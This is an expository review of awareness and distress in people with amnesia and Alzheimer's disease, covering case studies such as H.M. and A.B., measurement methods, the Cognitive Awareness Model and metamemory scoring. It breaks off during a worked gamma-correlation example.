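# Awareness of one's own memory loss and distress in amnesia

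## From not knowing to knowing: how people with amnesia differ

Amnesia is a severe loss of memory in a person whose other thinking stays largely intact. Someone with amnesia can often hold a conversation, follow a joke and score normally on an intelligence test, yet forget a few minutes later that the conversation took place. It results from damage to either the medial temporal lobes (the inner parts of the temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus) or the diencephalon (a region at the centre of the brain that includes the thalamus). Causes include encephalitis (inflammation of the brain), loss of oxygen, burst aneurysms, strokes, tumours, head injuries and Korsakoff's syndrome, which mostly affects people who have drunk heavily for years.

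*Anterograde* amnesia is the failure to form lasting memories of anything that happens after the onset of the condition, and *retrograde* amnesia is the loss of memories from before it. A patient known as E.P. had extreme forms of both. *Profound Amnesia After Damage to the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Stefanacci, Buffalo and colleagues, 2000) traces his condition to a viral encephalitis in 1992, when he was 70, which damaged the medial temporal lobes on both sides. Researchers then studied him for 14 years, and *Human amnesia and the medial temporal lobe* (2013) reports that he had no capacity for learning facts or events during that time. His retrograde loss reached back 40 to 50 years, according to UC San Diego's *Gone, But Not Forgotten*, but he could still recall his childhood on a farm in central California. Another patient, A.B., lost far less of his past. *Neuropsychological and neuropathological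 observations of a long-studied case of memory impairment* (Squire, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that his memory gap covered roughly the five years before his illness, and that his memories of early life were as detailed as those of healthy people.

People with amnesia also differ in whether they know that their memory is impaired, which a memory test alone does not show. Some insist that their memory is normal, some agree that it is poor but seem not to mind, and others know that it is poor and suffer. The natural explanation for the suffering is the knowledge. If it is right, a clinician who teaches a patient to recognise his own deficit may help him to cope, but may also give him a reason to despair. The explanation could also apply to an emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain run on a computer. If its operators restored it to an earlier saved state, it would lose its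 memory of everything it had experienced since, and whether that distressed it might depend on whether it knew about the loss.

### Awareness, insight and indifference

Researchers use "awareness" to mean a person's recognition that their memory is impaired, as far as a rating, questionnaire or test can show it. Insight also includes understanding what the impairment means for one's life. *Insight into memory deficits* (2010) traces the two concepts to different fields. Psychiatrists studied insight mainly in people with schizophrenia and other psychotic illnesses, and came to see it as having several parts, such as attributing one's symptoms correctly and knowing how the illness affects one in one's own surroundings. Neurologists and neuropsychologists mostly kept to the narrower question of whether a patient recognises a specific deficit.

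A patient can be partly aware of a memory problem but have almost no idea how it affects their life. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) describes a man who became severely amnesic after an aneurysm burst on the anterior communicating artery, a small vessel near the frontal lobes. When asked directly, he would admit to a "slight" memory problem, but he insisted that he could return to his old management job by taking notes and using a few similar strategies.

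*Anosognosia* is unawareness of one's own deficit that results from brain damage or disease. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word in 1914, and it was first widely used for stroke patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. McGlynn and Schacter distinguish it from defensive denial, in which a patient in some sense knows of the deficit but is unwilling to confront it. An interviewer may find the two hard to tell apart, since both kinds of patient will say that nothing is wrong. The difference is important for the study of distress because a patient with anosognosia has nothing to be upset about, as far as he can tell, whereas a patient in denial may be avoiding a frightening thought.

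Babinski also coined *anosodiaphoria*, for paralysed patients who acknowledged their condition but appeared entirely unconcerned. Something similar occurs in amnesia. Sergei Korsakoff, who described Korsakoff's syndrome in 1889, had a patient who was surprised to learn that he had forgotten seeing the examiner moments before, but then said that his memory had always been poor, so it did not worry him. In 1983, Volpe and Hirst reported two aneurysm patients who were aware of their amnesia ten days after surgery but apparently indifferent to its consequences. McGlynn and Schacter, who retell both reports, warn against equating indifference with unawareness, but allow that the aneurysm patients' indifference may reflect some unawareness. This doubt is reasonable, because Korsakoff's patient admitted that his memory was bad but did not realise that it had become worse, which would worry most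 people.

### Distress about the loss, other distress, and harm that nobody feels

A person distressed about memory loss is upset that they cannot remember, or afraid of how it will affect their work, their marriage or their sense of who they are.

People with amnesia may be miserable for different reasons. The illness that destroyed their memory may also have caused seizures, slow movements or a long hospital stay. The brain damage may alter mood directly, whatever the patient knows. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reviews lesion studies in which patients with hippocampal damage seem to score higher on measures of anxiety and depression. Both the patients and their close relatives rated the patients as more emotional and more socially anxious since the illness. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex,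 the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, show surprisingly little depression, although their injuries often severely affect their lives. This suggests that mood does not simply follow from how much a person has lost. The prefrontal damage may alter mood directly, or it may make patients reflect less on their condition, and the comparison cannot decide between these explanations. A high depression score in someone with amnesia is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of grief over memory loss.

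Amnesia can cause distress that is not about the amnesia itself. For example, a man who believes his memory is fine may be angry that his employer will not take him back. He might score the same on a depression questionnaire as someone who understands that his memory loss is why he cannot return to work.

Amnesia can harm people without distressing them, and this harm is easy to overlook. A person who retains nothing new loses the use of most of what happens to them, whether or not they mind. Being unaware of the loss adds further harms. McGlynn and Schacter point out that patients who do not know of a deficit are unlikely to benefit from treatment for it, or even to take part, and may insist on doing things they can no longer do. In dementia, Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025) link unawareness to poorer adherence to treatment and a reduced ability to recognise dangerous situations,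 in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*. A patient's calm is therefore a poor guide to how well they are doing.

### The range among patients

Unawareness of memory loss is most familiar from Korsakoff's syndrome. In a large 1971 study reviewed by McGlynn and Schacter, Victor, Adams and Collins found that most patients with the syndrome lacked insight. Many who failed every question on a test of retention still refused to admit to any memory defect. Others admitted under direct questioning that their memory was poor, but did not realise how poor it was or that it had changed recently. George Talland, who examined Korsakoff patients in the 1960s, met none who realised the full extent of their disability, though he saw some become aware over time. Two of Korsakoff's original patients took care to hide their problem in company, so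 they must have known about it. Patients with the same diagnosis can therefore differ in awareness, and a single patient's awareness may change.

H.M. is the best-known amnesic patient. In 1953 a surgeon removed large parts of his medial temporal lobes on both sides to relieve epilepsy. His general intelligence remained good, with an IQ of 116 at age 44, but the operation left him with profound and permanent anterograde amnesia. Milner, Corkin and Teuber reported in 1968 that he knew his memory was defective. McGlynn and Schacter repeat this report but caution that, as of 1989, nobody had formally assessed the extent of his awareness. It is therefore reasonably certain that he knew about the defect, but much less certain how much of it he grasped, or whether he kept the knowledge in mind for an hour or only for the length of a conversation about it.

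People who worked with H.M. over the decades found him courteous and even-tempered, quick to make jokes, and not visibly upset by the sight of his own ageing face in a mirror. His surgery had destroyed virtually the entire amygdaloid complex, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*. The amygdala, which sits just in front of the hippocampus, takes part in fear and other emotional responses. H.M. also had trouble reporting pain and rated his hunger much the same before and after a meal, so his dulled reactions extended to states that have little to do with memory. He may have been calm because he forgot from one moment to the next that anything was wrong, because he was less able to be upset by what he was aware of, or just because of his temperament. Since all of these explanations remain possible, his case cannot show that ignorance keeps people calm. It also cannot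 show that people who know about their memory loss are often content, because the claim about knowledge and distress presumably concerns people whose emotional responses are intact.

Other people with amnesia present the same difficulty. The structures whose loss causes amnesia lie next to the amygdala, and the same illness often damages both. *Human amnesia and the medial temporal lobe* reports that E.P.'s encephalitis also destroyed his amygdala. An examination of A.B.'s brain after his death found heavy cell loss in the amygdala. Any study of mood in people with medial temporal damage has to account for possible amygdala damage.

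A.B. nonetheless suffered. He was a clinical psychologist with a doctorate, a wife and seven children, and he was 39 when his heart stopped while he was jogging on a beach in September 1976. He had seizures for up to two days and was in a coma for ten days. Squire and colleagues attribute his brain damage to both the cardiac arrest and the seizures. The damage included the hippocampus, the thalamus and other parts of the diencephalon, with scattered losses across the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum. He still had an IQ of 119 and did well on tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage. His amnesia was moderately severe. His combined z-score on five tests of new learning (the number of standard deviations from a comparison group's average) was −4.06, close to the mean of −4.12 for nine patients with damage confined to the hippocampal region and well above E.P.'s score of −7.89.

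In the first months A.B. was depressed and agitated. He never went back to work, and Squire and colleagues write that he "struggled with the fact that he was disabled". His wife described him as pleasant but detached in company. In the laboratory he appeared to enjoy the test sessions, which he attended for 24 years. Squire and colleagues give no formal measure of his awareness, but he must have known he was disabled to struggle with it. He had also kept most of his professional knowledge, so his training made him better placed than most people to understand why he was disabled. But his disability also included a rigid, shuffling gait and slow hands, and it is unclear from the case history how much of his struggle concerned his memory and how much concerned his body and lost career. His early depression is even harder to interpret because it came soon after widespread brain injury.

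A.B.'s case is relevant to H.M.'s because severe damage to the amygdala did not protect A.B. from depression or from distress over his condition. The comparison is not exact, since some islands of intact cells remained in A.B.'s amygdala, while H.M. had almost nothing left of his. Still, A.B.'s case is enough to show that we cannot assume people will be content just because they have lost the amygdala.

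N.A. had a different and smaller injury, a lesion in the left dorsomedial nucleus of the thalamus. It left him amnesic for verbal material, but he was not disoriented and did not confabulate, meaning that he did not sincerely produce false memories. McGlynn and Schacter credit him with clear knowledge of his defect. He described the trouble as "not knowing whether I will remember something when I need to remember it". This description is unusually exact because it identifies what made his bad memory hard to live with, which was that he could not tell in advance when it would fail him. McGlynn and Schacter report what he knew about his memory loss but not how he felt about it, so his case is an example of good awareness but not evidence of either distress or calm.

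Others knew just as clearly, despite severe amnesia. Rose and Symonds examined four patients in 1960 who had severe memory loss after encephalitis, and found all four acutely aware of it. One explained that events "don't seem to impress themselves on my mind". Oliver Zangwill described a young soldier, amnesic after meningitis, who called his memory "desperate", which could be an assessment or an expression of distress, and is perhaps both. G.A., the subject of *Like a rolling stone*, was 19 when surgeons removed a cyst from his brain and cut the front part of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus. Afterwards he had dense anterograde amnesia and a constant urge to eat, and apparently a high degree of insight into both. Seven years later, a psychologist at his brain injury service referred him for psychotherapy, believing he might benefit from working through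 what had happened to him. The referral reflects the psychologist's judgement, so it is less direct evidence than a statement from G.A. himself would be.

Some patients with severe amnesia describe it accurately, while some Korsakoff patients deny it despite repeated memory failures, so severity alone does not determine awareness. McGlynn and Schacter conclude that forgetting one's own forgetfulness cannot fully explain unawareness, and they note that unaware patients tend to show signs of frontal-lobe damage. They also consider patients aware during an episode of transient global amnesia, a sudden and severe amnesia that clears within a day.

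Some states also lie between not knowing about one's memory loss and knowing about it. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* concerns people with very severe amnesia who repeatedly have a sudden, brief feeling of waking up, although they were not asleep. Someone with this feeling has noticed some kind of break. They may conclude that their memory is at fault, or they may explain the break in another way.

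### How researchers measure awareness

Most of the judgements above come from conversations in which a doctor questioned a patient and then recorded the patient as "aware" or "unaware". To compare groups of patients, or to relate awareness to depression, researchers need a scale. Gallingani and colleagues sort the available scales into three types.

In a *clinician rating*, a doctor or psychologist interviews the patient, usually also speaks to a relative or carer, and then rates the patient's awareness on a short scale, such as full, partial or none. This is quick, and an experienced clinician can take account of hesitation, evasion and context, but the result depends heavily on who does the rating and what they ask.

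A *patient-informant discrepancy* is the difference between two total scores on the same set of questions. The patient answers questions about how well they manage, and someone who knows them well answers the same questions about the patient. Researchers may use the difference as a continuous measure, or choose a cut-off and class everyone above it as unaware. The Anosognosia Questionnaire-Dementia is a widely used questionnaire of this kind.

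The *patient-performance discrepancy* uses a test instead of an informant. The patient estimates how well they will do, or have done, on a memory task, and the researcher compares the estimate with the actual score. This measures awareness at the time of the task, whereas the clinician's rating and the informant's questionnaire record a general opinion. Feeling-of-knowing tests, in which people predict whether they will recognise an answer they cannot recall, are the same type of measure.

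The aneurysm patient who wanted his management job back shows what these tools can add to an interview. He and his wife filled in the same questionnaires about his memory. He consistently and substantially understated his impairment compared with her ratings and his results on memory tests. He also rated her memory, and did so quite accurately, so he was not simply a bad judge of memory in general. A severely amnesic woman who had survived encephalitis also completed several of these questionnaires, and her ratings of her own memory were almost identical to her husband's ratings of it.

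The investigators then tried to correct the man's view of his memory. They gave him lists of words and actions to remember, asked him to predict how many he would recall, and afterwards discussed with him how his predictions differed from his results. His predictions dropped closer to his actual scores, and his answers to general questions about his memory also became more realistic. His answers about specific situations, especially at work, mostly stayed the same. A researcher could therefore have classed him as aware or unaware in the same week, depending on which questions they counted.

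Discrepancy scores have a further weakness, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a questionnaire lists ten everyday memory tasks, each rated from 0 (no difficulty) to 3 (constant difficulty), so totals range from 0 to 30. A man rates his own difficulty at 8 and his wife rates it at 15, so his discrepancy score is 15 − 8 = 7. If the researchers class anyone who scores 10 or more as unaware, he counts as aware.

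If his wife has gone months without a proper night's sleep and every repeated question grates on her, she may mark five of the ten items one point higher than she otherwise would. Her total then rises to 20 and his score to 12. He now counts as "unaware", though neither his memory nor what he knows about it has changed. His own mood can lower the score. If he is in low spirits and judges himself harshly, he may rate his difficulty at 14, and with a rested wife his score drops to 1.

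| Invented figures | His rating of himself | Her rating of him | Discrepancy | Class at a cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife rested | 8 | 15 | 7 | Aware |
| Wife exhausted | 8 | 20 | 12 | Unaware |
| Wife rested, patient in low spirits | 14 | 15 | 1 | Aware |

The last row makes it harder to show that awareness causes depression, because a depressed person who is self-critical will look more aware than a cheerful one, even if both understand their condition equally well.

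Some studies hint at the informant's influence. In a study of 12 people with Alzheimer's disease by Clare and colleagues, reviewed by Gallingani and colleagues, greater anosognosia went with more depression in the *caregivers*. Perhaps patients who do not know that they are ill wear their families down, or perhaps worn-down relatives give bleaker ratings, but the study is too small to show which. In a study of 47 patients, Verhülsdonk and colleagues found that anosognosia rose with depression as reported by informants, but had no relation to depression as reported by patients. This pattern would appear if an informant's low mood affected their answers to both questionnaires, but also if patients who are unaware of their memory loss are unaware of their moods as well.

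A performance discrepancy, the gap between a person's predicted and actual scores on a memory test, doesn't depend on the judgment of a spouse who may be tired. But it measures something narrower, since a person may know very well that their memory is failing and still guess badly at how many words they will recall from a list. Gallingani and colleagues report no consensus on which method is the most accurate, and some studies combine them.

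### How common unawareness is

The best-known figures come from Alzheimer's disease, which is related to amnesia in the strict sense but distinct from it, since it usually begins with memory loss and then impairs thinking more broadly. Estimates of how many people with Alzheimer's dementia have anosognosia range from 20% to 80%.

This range is too wide to be much use as an estimate, and Gallingani and colleagues give two likely causes, differences in method and in the stage of the disease. Studies use different instruments and different thresholds for unawareness, and the proportion rises when they count milder forms. In the invented example, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 6 would have reclassified the rested wife's husband from aware to unaware. Anosognosia also generally worsens as dementia progresses, although some studies found mixed results or no change, so a clinic that sees people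 early will tend to report less of it than a nursing home. Precise figures for each method at each stage do not yet exist. Patients also differ in what they fail to notice. Someone may recognise their forgetfulness but not a change in their behaviour, so a study that scores the two together will get a different result from one that measures awareness of memory loss alone.

### The claim in two parts

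The claim under test is that distress over memory loss comes from knowing about it. On one reading, half of it is true by definition, because nobody can be upset *about* having lost their memory without at least suspecting that they have. The version worth testing is causal, that when memory loss makes people suffer, it does so because they know about it.

- **Knowing is necessary.** Memory loss distresses only those who know, at least dimly, that their memory has failed. Against this would count a person whom amnesia itself leaves frightened or miserable, and who has no idea that forgetting is the reason. A person whose misery comes from seizures or from a direct effect of the damage on mood would not count against it.

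- **Knowing is sufficient.** Anyone who knows that their memory has failed will be distressed about it. In this strict form, one person with full insight, working emotions and no distress is enough to refute it. A weaker form holds only that knowing makes distress more likely or more severe, and testing that takes comparisons between groups of patients.

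## How a person learns that their memory is failing, and where this breaks down

People can only know that their memory is poor if they remember some of the times it failed. Someone who misses an appointment, and by evening has also forgotten the phone call about it, can't use the episode as evidence that their memory is failing. Patients could therefore be unaware of their memory loss simply because they forget their memory failures.

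But the four patients whom Rose and Symonds examined had severe amnesia and knew it. Memory and awareness are also not consistently related in Alzheimer's disease. Ansell (2003), in *Anosognosia in Older People with Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease*, reviews several studies in which people with worse memories were less aware of the problem, and others that found no such relation. To explain these findings, we need an account of how a person gets from single memory failures to a general belief about their memory.

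### From a failure to a belief

McGlynn and Schacter suggested in 1989 that the brain has a "conscious awareness system", based in the parietal lobes towards the back of the head, which receives the output of separate modules for abilities such as memory and movement. In their account, this system is connected to an executive system in the frontal lobes, which organises and monitors complex activity. Damage to the awareness system would leave a person unaware of all their deficits. If a single module lost its connection to the system, the person would be unaware only of problems with that ability, so a stroke patient might fail to notice his paralysed arm but still complain about his speech. Damage to the executive system would leave a person unaware of more complex deficits, including memory loss.

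This fits the frontal signs that McGlynn and Schacter noted in unaware patients. People with amnesia who lack these signs usually know they have it. In Alzheimer's disease the evidence is mixed. Ansell cites Michon and colleagues (1994), who found that patients who were less aware of their memory loss did worse on tests of executive ability, regardless of the overall severity of their dementia. Clare (2001) measured awareness in three ways and found no link with such tests. Lopez and colleagues (1994) did find a link, but brain scans of the least aware patients did not show greater shrinkage of the frontal lobes.

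McGlynn and Schacter's account also does not explain why the same person may be aware of a problem at one moment and unaware of it later. In 1998 Agnew and Morris called it a "skeleton model" and added two parts to it, a stored picture of the person's own abilities and a comparator that checks events against that picture. Their model has four steps:

1. A memory failure occurs, and the person experiences it as an event.
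2. The comparator, which Agnew and Morris place in the executive system, checks the event against the stored picture. The picture belongs to semantic memory, which holds facts, whereas episodic memory holds particular experiences.
3. If the event and the picture disagree, the mismatch reaches awareness, and the person realises that their memory has let them down.
4. The stored picture changes to take account of the mismatch.

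Researchers now call this the Cognitive Awareness Model, which *Anosognosia in dementia with Lewy bodies* (2021) describes as the most widely accepted theory of anosognosia. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (2026), the comparison uses attention, working memory and mental flexibility, while the updating depends on consolidating new memories. A person could therefore lose the ability to make the comparison but still be able to update, or the reverse.

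The fourth step suggests an answer to the puzzle about remembering one's own forgetting. Once a person's picture of their own memory has changed, they no longer need to recall any single failure, just as most people know the capital of France without recalling how they learned it. N.A. may have known about his memory in this way. It is less clear how someone who retains almost no new facts could change that picture. Repetition may help, since people with amnesia have new failures every day, and relatives and doctors keep telling them what is wrong.

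### One missed appointment

For example, a retired teacher who believes she never misses appointments might miss one with her dentist and get a call from the receptionist asking where she is. If all four steps work, she is surprised, because this is unlike her. After two or three more such calls, she comes to think her memory is unreliable and hangs a calendar by the front door.

In *mnemonic anosognosia* the first three steps work, but the stored picture does not change. She is embarrassed on the phone and may say her memory is getting terrible. But at supper she sincerely tells her daughter that her memory is as good as ever, and the next missed appointment will surprise her just as much. Agnew and Morris thought that such patients might still change their behaviour or emotional reactions after failures without knowing why.

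In *executive anosognosia*, the comparator fails. She accepts that the appointment was for half past ten and that she was at home, and she may even remember the call the next day. But she never compares this with her belief that she keeps her appointments, so it teaches her nothing about her memory. Agnew and Morris did not expect her behaviour to change even unconsciously, because the comparator has no mismatch to pass on.

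In *primary anosognosia* the comparator detects the mismatch, but the awareness system has failed, so she never becomes conscious of the mismatch. She would be just as unaware of a weak arm or poor eyesight, because the same system serves every ability. Unconscious learning can continue, so she might still start keeping her diary next to the phone without being able to say why. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes this type more broadly, as a breakdown in the connections that carry information up to awareness or regulate it from above.

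If a doctor had asked her on Monday whether she had trouble with her memory, she would have said no in all three cases. To tell them apart, the doctor would have to ask again straight after a failure and again after a delay. Her answer would change to yes and then back to no only in mnemonic anosognosia. The executive and primary types are harder to separate because she would say no every time. The doctor would have to find out whether she was also unaware of problems unrelated to memory. The types may well occur together, since Alzheimer's disease usually damages the hippocampus and its surroundings first and then spreads to the frontal and parietal lobes.

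### The petrified self

Mnemonic anosognosia leaves people with a self-image that dates from before the illness, described metaphorically as the "petrified self". According to Lenzoni and colleagues, anterograde amnesia stops new information from reaching the self-image, and the old self-image survives because it rests on facts that the person learned long ago and has often rehearsed. A teacher, for example, knows that she was punctual for forty years and has no newer memories to contradict it.

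Research on autobiographical memory mostly supports the second part. People with Alzheimer's disease generally remember their distant past better than recent events. They lose the details of particular episodes early in the disease but often keep general facts about their own lives until later. They also tend to imagine their future around the same themes as their past, which Lenzoni and colleagues suggest may make it harder for them to appreciate what the disease will do to them. If so, an outdated self-image affects insight as well as awareness, because a person who pictures next year as a continuation of their working life has not grasped what their diagnosis means.

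Lenzoni and colleagues clarify that the metaphor does not mean people with Alzheimer's disease are "dead inside" or cannot change. In a study of life stories, people with mild dementia could still use their memories to reflect on whether they were the same person as before, and they were more concerned about changes in themselves than healthy people their age were. This suggests that their self-image had not stopped updating altogether. The metaphor also covers only what people say about themselves when asked. Other parts of selfhood, such as awareness of one's own body, may last into the final stages.

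### Testing the memory account

If the account is right, people with mnemonic anosognosia should become more aware of their poor memory while they experience it failing, and then lose that awareness. Ansell and Bucks (2006) tested this directly in *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*. The experiment in Ansell's thesis, which appears to be the basis for that paper, compared 18 people with early Alzheimer's disease with 18 healthy older people. It excluded anyone whose answers to a short questionnaire suggested depression.

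The participants first answered six yes-or-no questions about everyday memory problems. They then predicted how many words they would recall from a list of ten, read the words aloud one at a time, predicted again, and tried to recall the words. After each list they rated how well they had done compared with what they had expected. They did this for three lists, then answered the six questions again. For the next 20 minutes they did a reading test and chatted about holidays and family, with the conversation steered away from memory. Finally they answered the six questions a third time and made one more prediction.

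The people with Alzheimer's disease overestimated how much they would recall, but their predictions became more accurate after they had seen the words. They also admitted to more everyday memory problems after the three lists than before, which means they applied what had happened in the test to their memory in general.

The result after the twenty-minute delay is less clear. The patients' predictions became somewhat less accurate again but stayed better than at the start, and Ansell concludes that they kept much of what they had learned about their memory. Under the model, we would not expect this from people who cannot update their self-image. But their third set of answers to the six questions did not differ significantly from the first or second, and with only 18 people, the test could not show whether their general awareness had lasted or faded. The answers to one question did follow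 the expected pattern. When asked whether their memory was as good as ever, the patients admitted to a problem about as often as their relatives reported one, but only straight after the lists, and twenty minutes later their answers had returned to where they began.

Twenty minutes may also be too short a delay, particularly because the researcher who had just tested the participants was still in the room. Lenzoni and colleagues cite another experiment in which people with Alzheimer's disease made better estimates after a test than before it, but had returned to their original estimates an hour later. That result supports the memory account more strongly than Ansell's results do.

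Other patients don't fit mnemonic anosognosia. After the lists, half of Ansell's patients changed their answers to the six questions by a point or less, although some of these were already fully aware. Those who started and stayed unaware had the worst average score on a test of executive ability, as the model predicts, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* (Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Benke and Karagiannis of patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Almost half overestimated their memory and did not revise their judgement even after direct feedback, so they failed at an earlier step than storage.

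There is also some evidence that a person can detect an error without becoming conscious of it. Razafimahatratra and colleagues, whose work Tsouvala and colleagues review, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 51 older people who had no cognitive impairment but had deposits of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain years before the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease appear. In those who went on to develop the disease, the brain's first response to a mistake remained normal, but a later response, linked to consciously noticing the mistake, became weaker.

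Gagliardi and Vannini (2022), in *Episodic Memory Impairment Mediates the Loss of Awareness in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, tested the memory account differently, using data on about 900 people from a large North American research database. Roughly 360 were cognitively normal, 430 had mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living) and 111 had dementia. Participants and informants each rated how the participant's everyday abilities compared with ten years earlier, and the difference between their ratings served as the measure of awareness. Participants also had a brain scan for amyloid and took tests of delayed story recall and executive ability.

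People with more amyloid tend to be less aware, and Gagliardi and Vannini tested whether poor memory helps explain why. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relation between two things runs through a third. In the group with mild cognitive impairment, people with more amyloid recalled less of the story, and those who recalled less were also less aware. Story recall accounted for a little under a quarter of the total relation between amyloid and awareness. Performance on the executive test did not account for a significant part.

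Memory therefore leaves most of the relation unexplained, and the analysis has other limits. Each person was measured only once, so it shows that people with lower memory scores were less aware, but not that a person's awareness falls as their memory declines. The effect did not appear in the dementia group, perhaps because nearly everyone in it had very low memory scores, or because the group was small. The executive test required people to switch quickly between numbers and letters, which may have little to do with comparing one's performance with one's expectations, as Gagliardi and Vannini acknowledge. Their result is therefore not good evidence against executive anosognosia.

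The ratings fit the idea of a petrified self rather well. On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean greater decline, people with mild cognitive impairment rated themselves 1.81 on average and people with dementia rated themselves 1.85, almost the same. The average ratings from people who knew them were much further apart, at 1.70 for those with mild cognitive impairment and 2.71 for those with dementia. However, a failure to detect mistakes would produce the same pattern, so the ratings don't show which step has broken down.

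### Denial as an explanation

Some psychologists think that much of what looks like anosognosia is defensive denial. On this view, Alzheimer's disease threatens a person's sense of who they are, and denial, conscious or not, protects it. The idea goes back at least to Weinstein and Kahn's *Denial of Illness* (1955).

The best evidence for denial is that some patients give different answers in different settings. Ansell reports that Weinstein, Friedland and Wagner (1994) found people with Alzheimer's disease who denied their problems in a clinical interview but freely admitted them elsewhere. Those who had tended toward denial earlier in life also had less insight. In another study, adults with brain injuries most often overestimated their ability to manage money, to drive, and to tell when they had upset someone, abilities that matter a great deal to independence and self-respect. In some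 studies, patients who are more aware also tend to be more depressed, which supporters of the denial theory take as a sign that unawareness protects people.

There are good reasons to doubt that denial is the main cause. Unawareness usually becomes more common as dementia gets worse, but a badly impaired person should find it harder to keep up a psychological defence. The personality findings depend on someone's recollection of what the patient was once like. Seiffer and Clare (2003) found no connection between unawareness and an avoidant way of coping with dementia. Ansell's own experiment also counts against denial for at least some patients, since people protecting themselves from the truth have little reason to admit to more everyday problems after doing badly on three word lists.

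Denial may explain some cases even if it does not explain all of them. The teacher's assurance to her daughter could come from an outdated self-image, fear of losing her driving licence, or a wish not to worry anybody. Families can also make patients less aware of their memory loss by keeping a diagnosis from them or quietly taking over the tasks that would reveal the problem. Clare has proposed a model in which brain damage, coping style and social surroundings all affect awareness. This is plausible, but it makes individual cases harder to judge, because a single questionnaire score cannot show how much each factor contributes.

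### How awareness changes during Alzheimer's disease

Tsouvala and colleagues reviewed 42 studies published between 2016 and 2026, 14 of which followed people over time. They found that awareness follows a less regular course than starting out normal and declining along with memory. The review does not combine the results into a single estimate because the studies measured awareness in such different ways.

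In the earliest stage, many people complain that their memory is getting worse while they still score normally on tests, a condition known as subjective cognitive decline. In several studies, people with normal scores and amyloid in their brains rated their own memory as worse than others did. Researchers call this heightened awareness, but that term may overstate how much these people know about their memory, since Tsouvala and colleagues note that emotional factors seem to drive such complaints more than cognitive ones. An anxious person with a normal memory would make much the same complaints. Not everyone goes through this stage, and some people with amyloid are already less aware of their memory problems than their relatives are, even while their test scores are normal.

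Findings are most mixed in mild cognitive impairment. In some studies most patients judged their memory realistically, while in others they were already overconfident. Studies largely agree that awareness is much reduced in dementia, although individual patients differ.

Hanseeuw and colleagues (2020) followed 1,070 people for up to three years to estimate when these changes occur. Cognitively normal people with amyloid showed heightened awareness until about 1.6 years before a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, after which their awareness declined. Those who went on to develop dementia reached anosognosia about three years before its onset. These are group averages, so they cannot be used to predict how long an individual patient's awareness will last.

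People with mild cognitive impairment who lack awareness are also more likely to develop dementia. Therriault and colleagues followed 468 people whose impairment mainly affected memory, and found that those with impaired awareness were almost three times as likely to progress to dementia within two years. In a smaller study by Bastin and colleagues, 23 of 44 patients developed Alzheimer's disease within four years, and every patient with anosognosia was among those 23. But Silva and colleagues followed 34 patients for two years and found that awareness was a poor predictor. Some of the larger studies share participants or at least a database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

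Unawareness of a problem and lack of concern about it (anosodiaphoria) may also develop at different times. Munro and colleagues followed 33 people with mild cognitive impairment. Those who later developed dementia were less aware of their poor memory at the start. Anosodiaphoria did not predict who would develop dementia and seemed to appear later in the disease.

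## Judging one's own memory: the tests and the brain regions

*Metamemory* is a person's knowledge and judgement of their own memory. It includes general opinions, such as "my memory is terrible", and judgements about single items. Psychologists also test whether these single-item judgements are accurate. For example, a man who cannot recall the capital of Australia may feel sure that he would recognise the name, and psychologists can check by showing him a list of cities.

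Item-by-item tests do not depend on an informant's ratings. They also examine whether a person can tell a good answer from a bad one, an ability people presumably need in order to notice their failures and learn that their memory is poor.

### Predictions and confidence

In a *feeling-of-knowing* test, people try to recall something, and when they fail, they predict whether they will recognise it. Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues (2021), in *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, showed people 20 pairs of loosely related words for five seconds each. The researchers then presented the first word of each pair and asked for the second. After each attempt, participants predicted, yes or no, whether they would recognise the second word later. Finally, participants tried to pick it out from five words. The researchers counted only predictions about words that the person had failed to recall.

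A *judgement of learning* comes earlier, while the person is still studying. After reading "lake – bottle", they estimate how likely they are to recall "bottle" when they see "lake" again. A *confidence rating* comes last, after the person has given an answer, when they say how sure they are that it is right.

People base these judgements on indirect clues rather than looking directly at what is stored in their memory. According to a theory of feeling-of-knowing that Bastin and colleagues describe, people first register how familiar the question seems. If it seems familiar enough, they search for the answer and base their prediction on how much they can recall about it. The man who can't name the Australian capital may recall that it begins with C and is not Sydney, so he predicts that he will recognise it. People with amnesia could therefore make poor predictions just because they recall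 so few fragments. When they rate their confidence, by contrast, they have an actual answer to consider.

### Getting the order right and being overconfident

The usual score for such judgements is the *gamma correlation*. To calculate it, a researcher takes every pair of items in which the person recognised one and not the other. The pair is concordant if the person gave the recognised item the higher rating, and discordant if they gave it the lower rating. Then:

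γ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

A gamma of 1 means the person always gave the higher rating to the item they later recognised. Zero means their ratings were no better than guesses, and −1 means they always had the order backwards.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara each fail to answer five questions, A to E, and estimate their chance of recognising each answer. All three then recognise the answers to questions A, B and D but not to C and E.

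| Question | Recognised? | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Clara's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| B | Yes | 70% | 95% | 50% |
| C | No | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| D | Yes | 50% | 85% | 70% |
| E | No | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Average estimate | 60% recognised | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Gamma | | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The six pairs to count are A–C, A–E, B–C, B–E, D–C and D–E. Anna put five of them in the right order but got D–C wrong, because she gave C a better chance than D. Her gamma is therefore (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.67.

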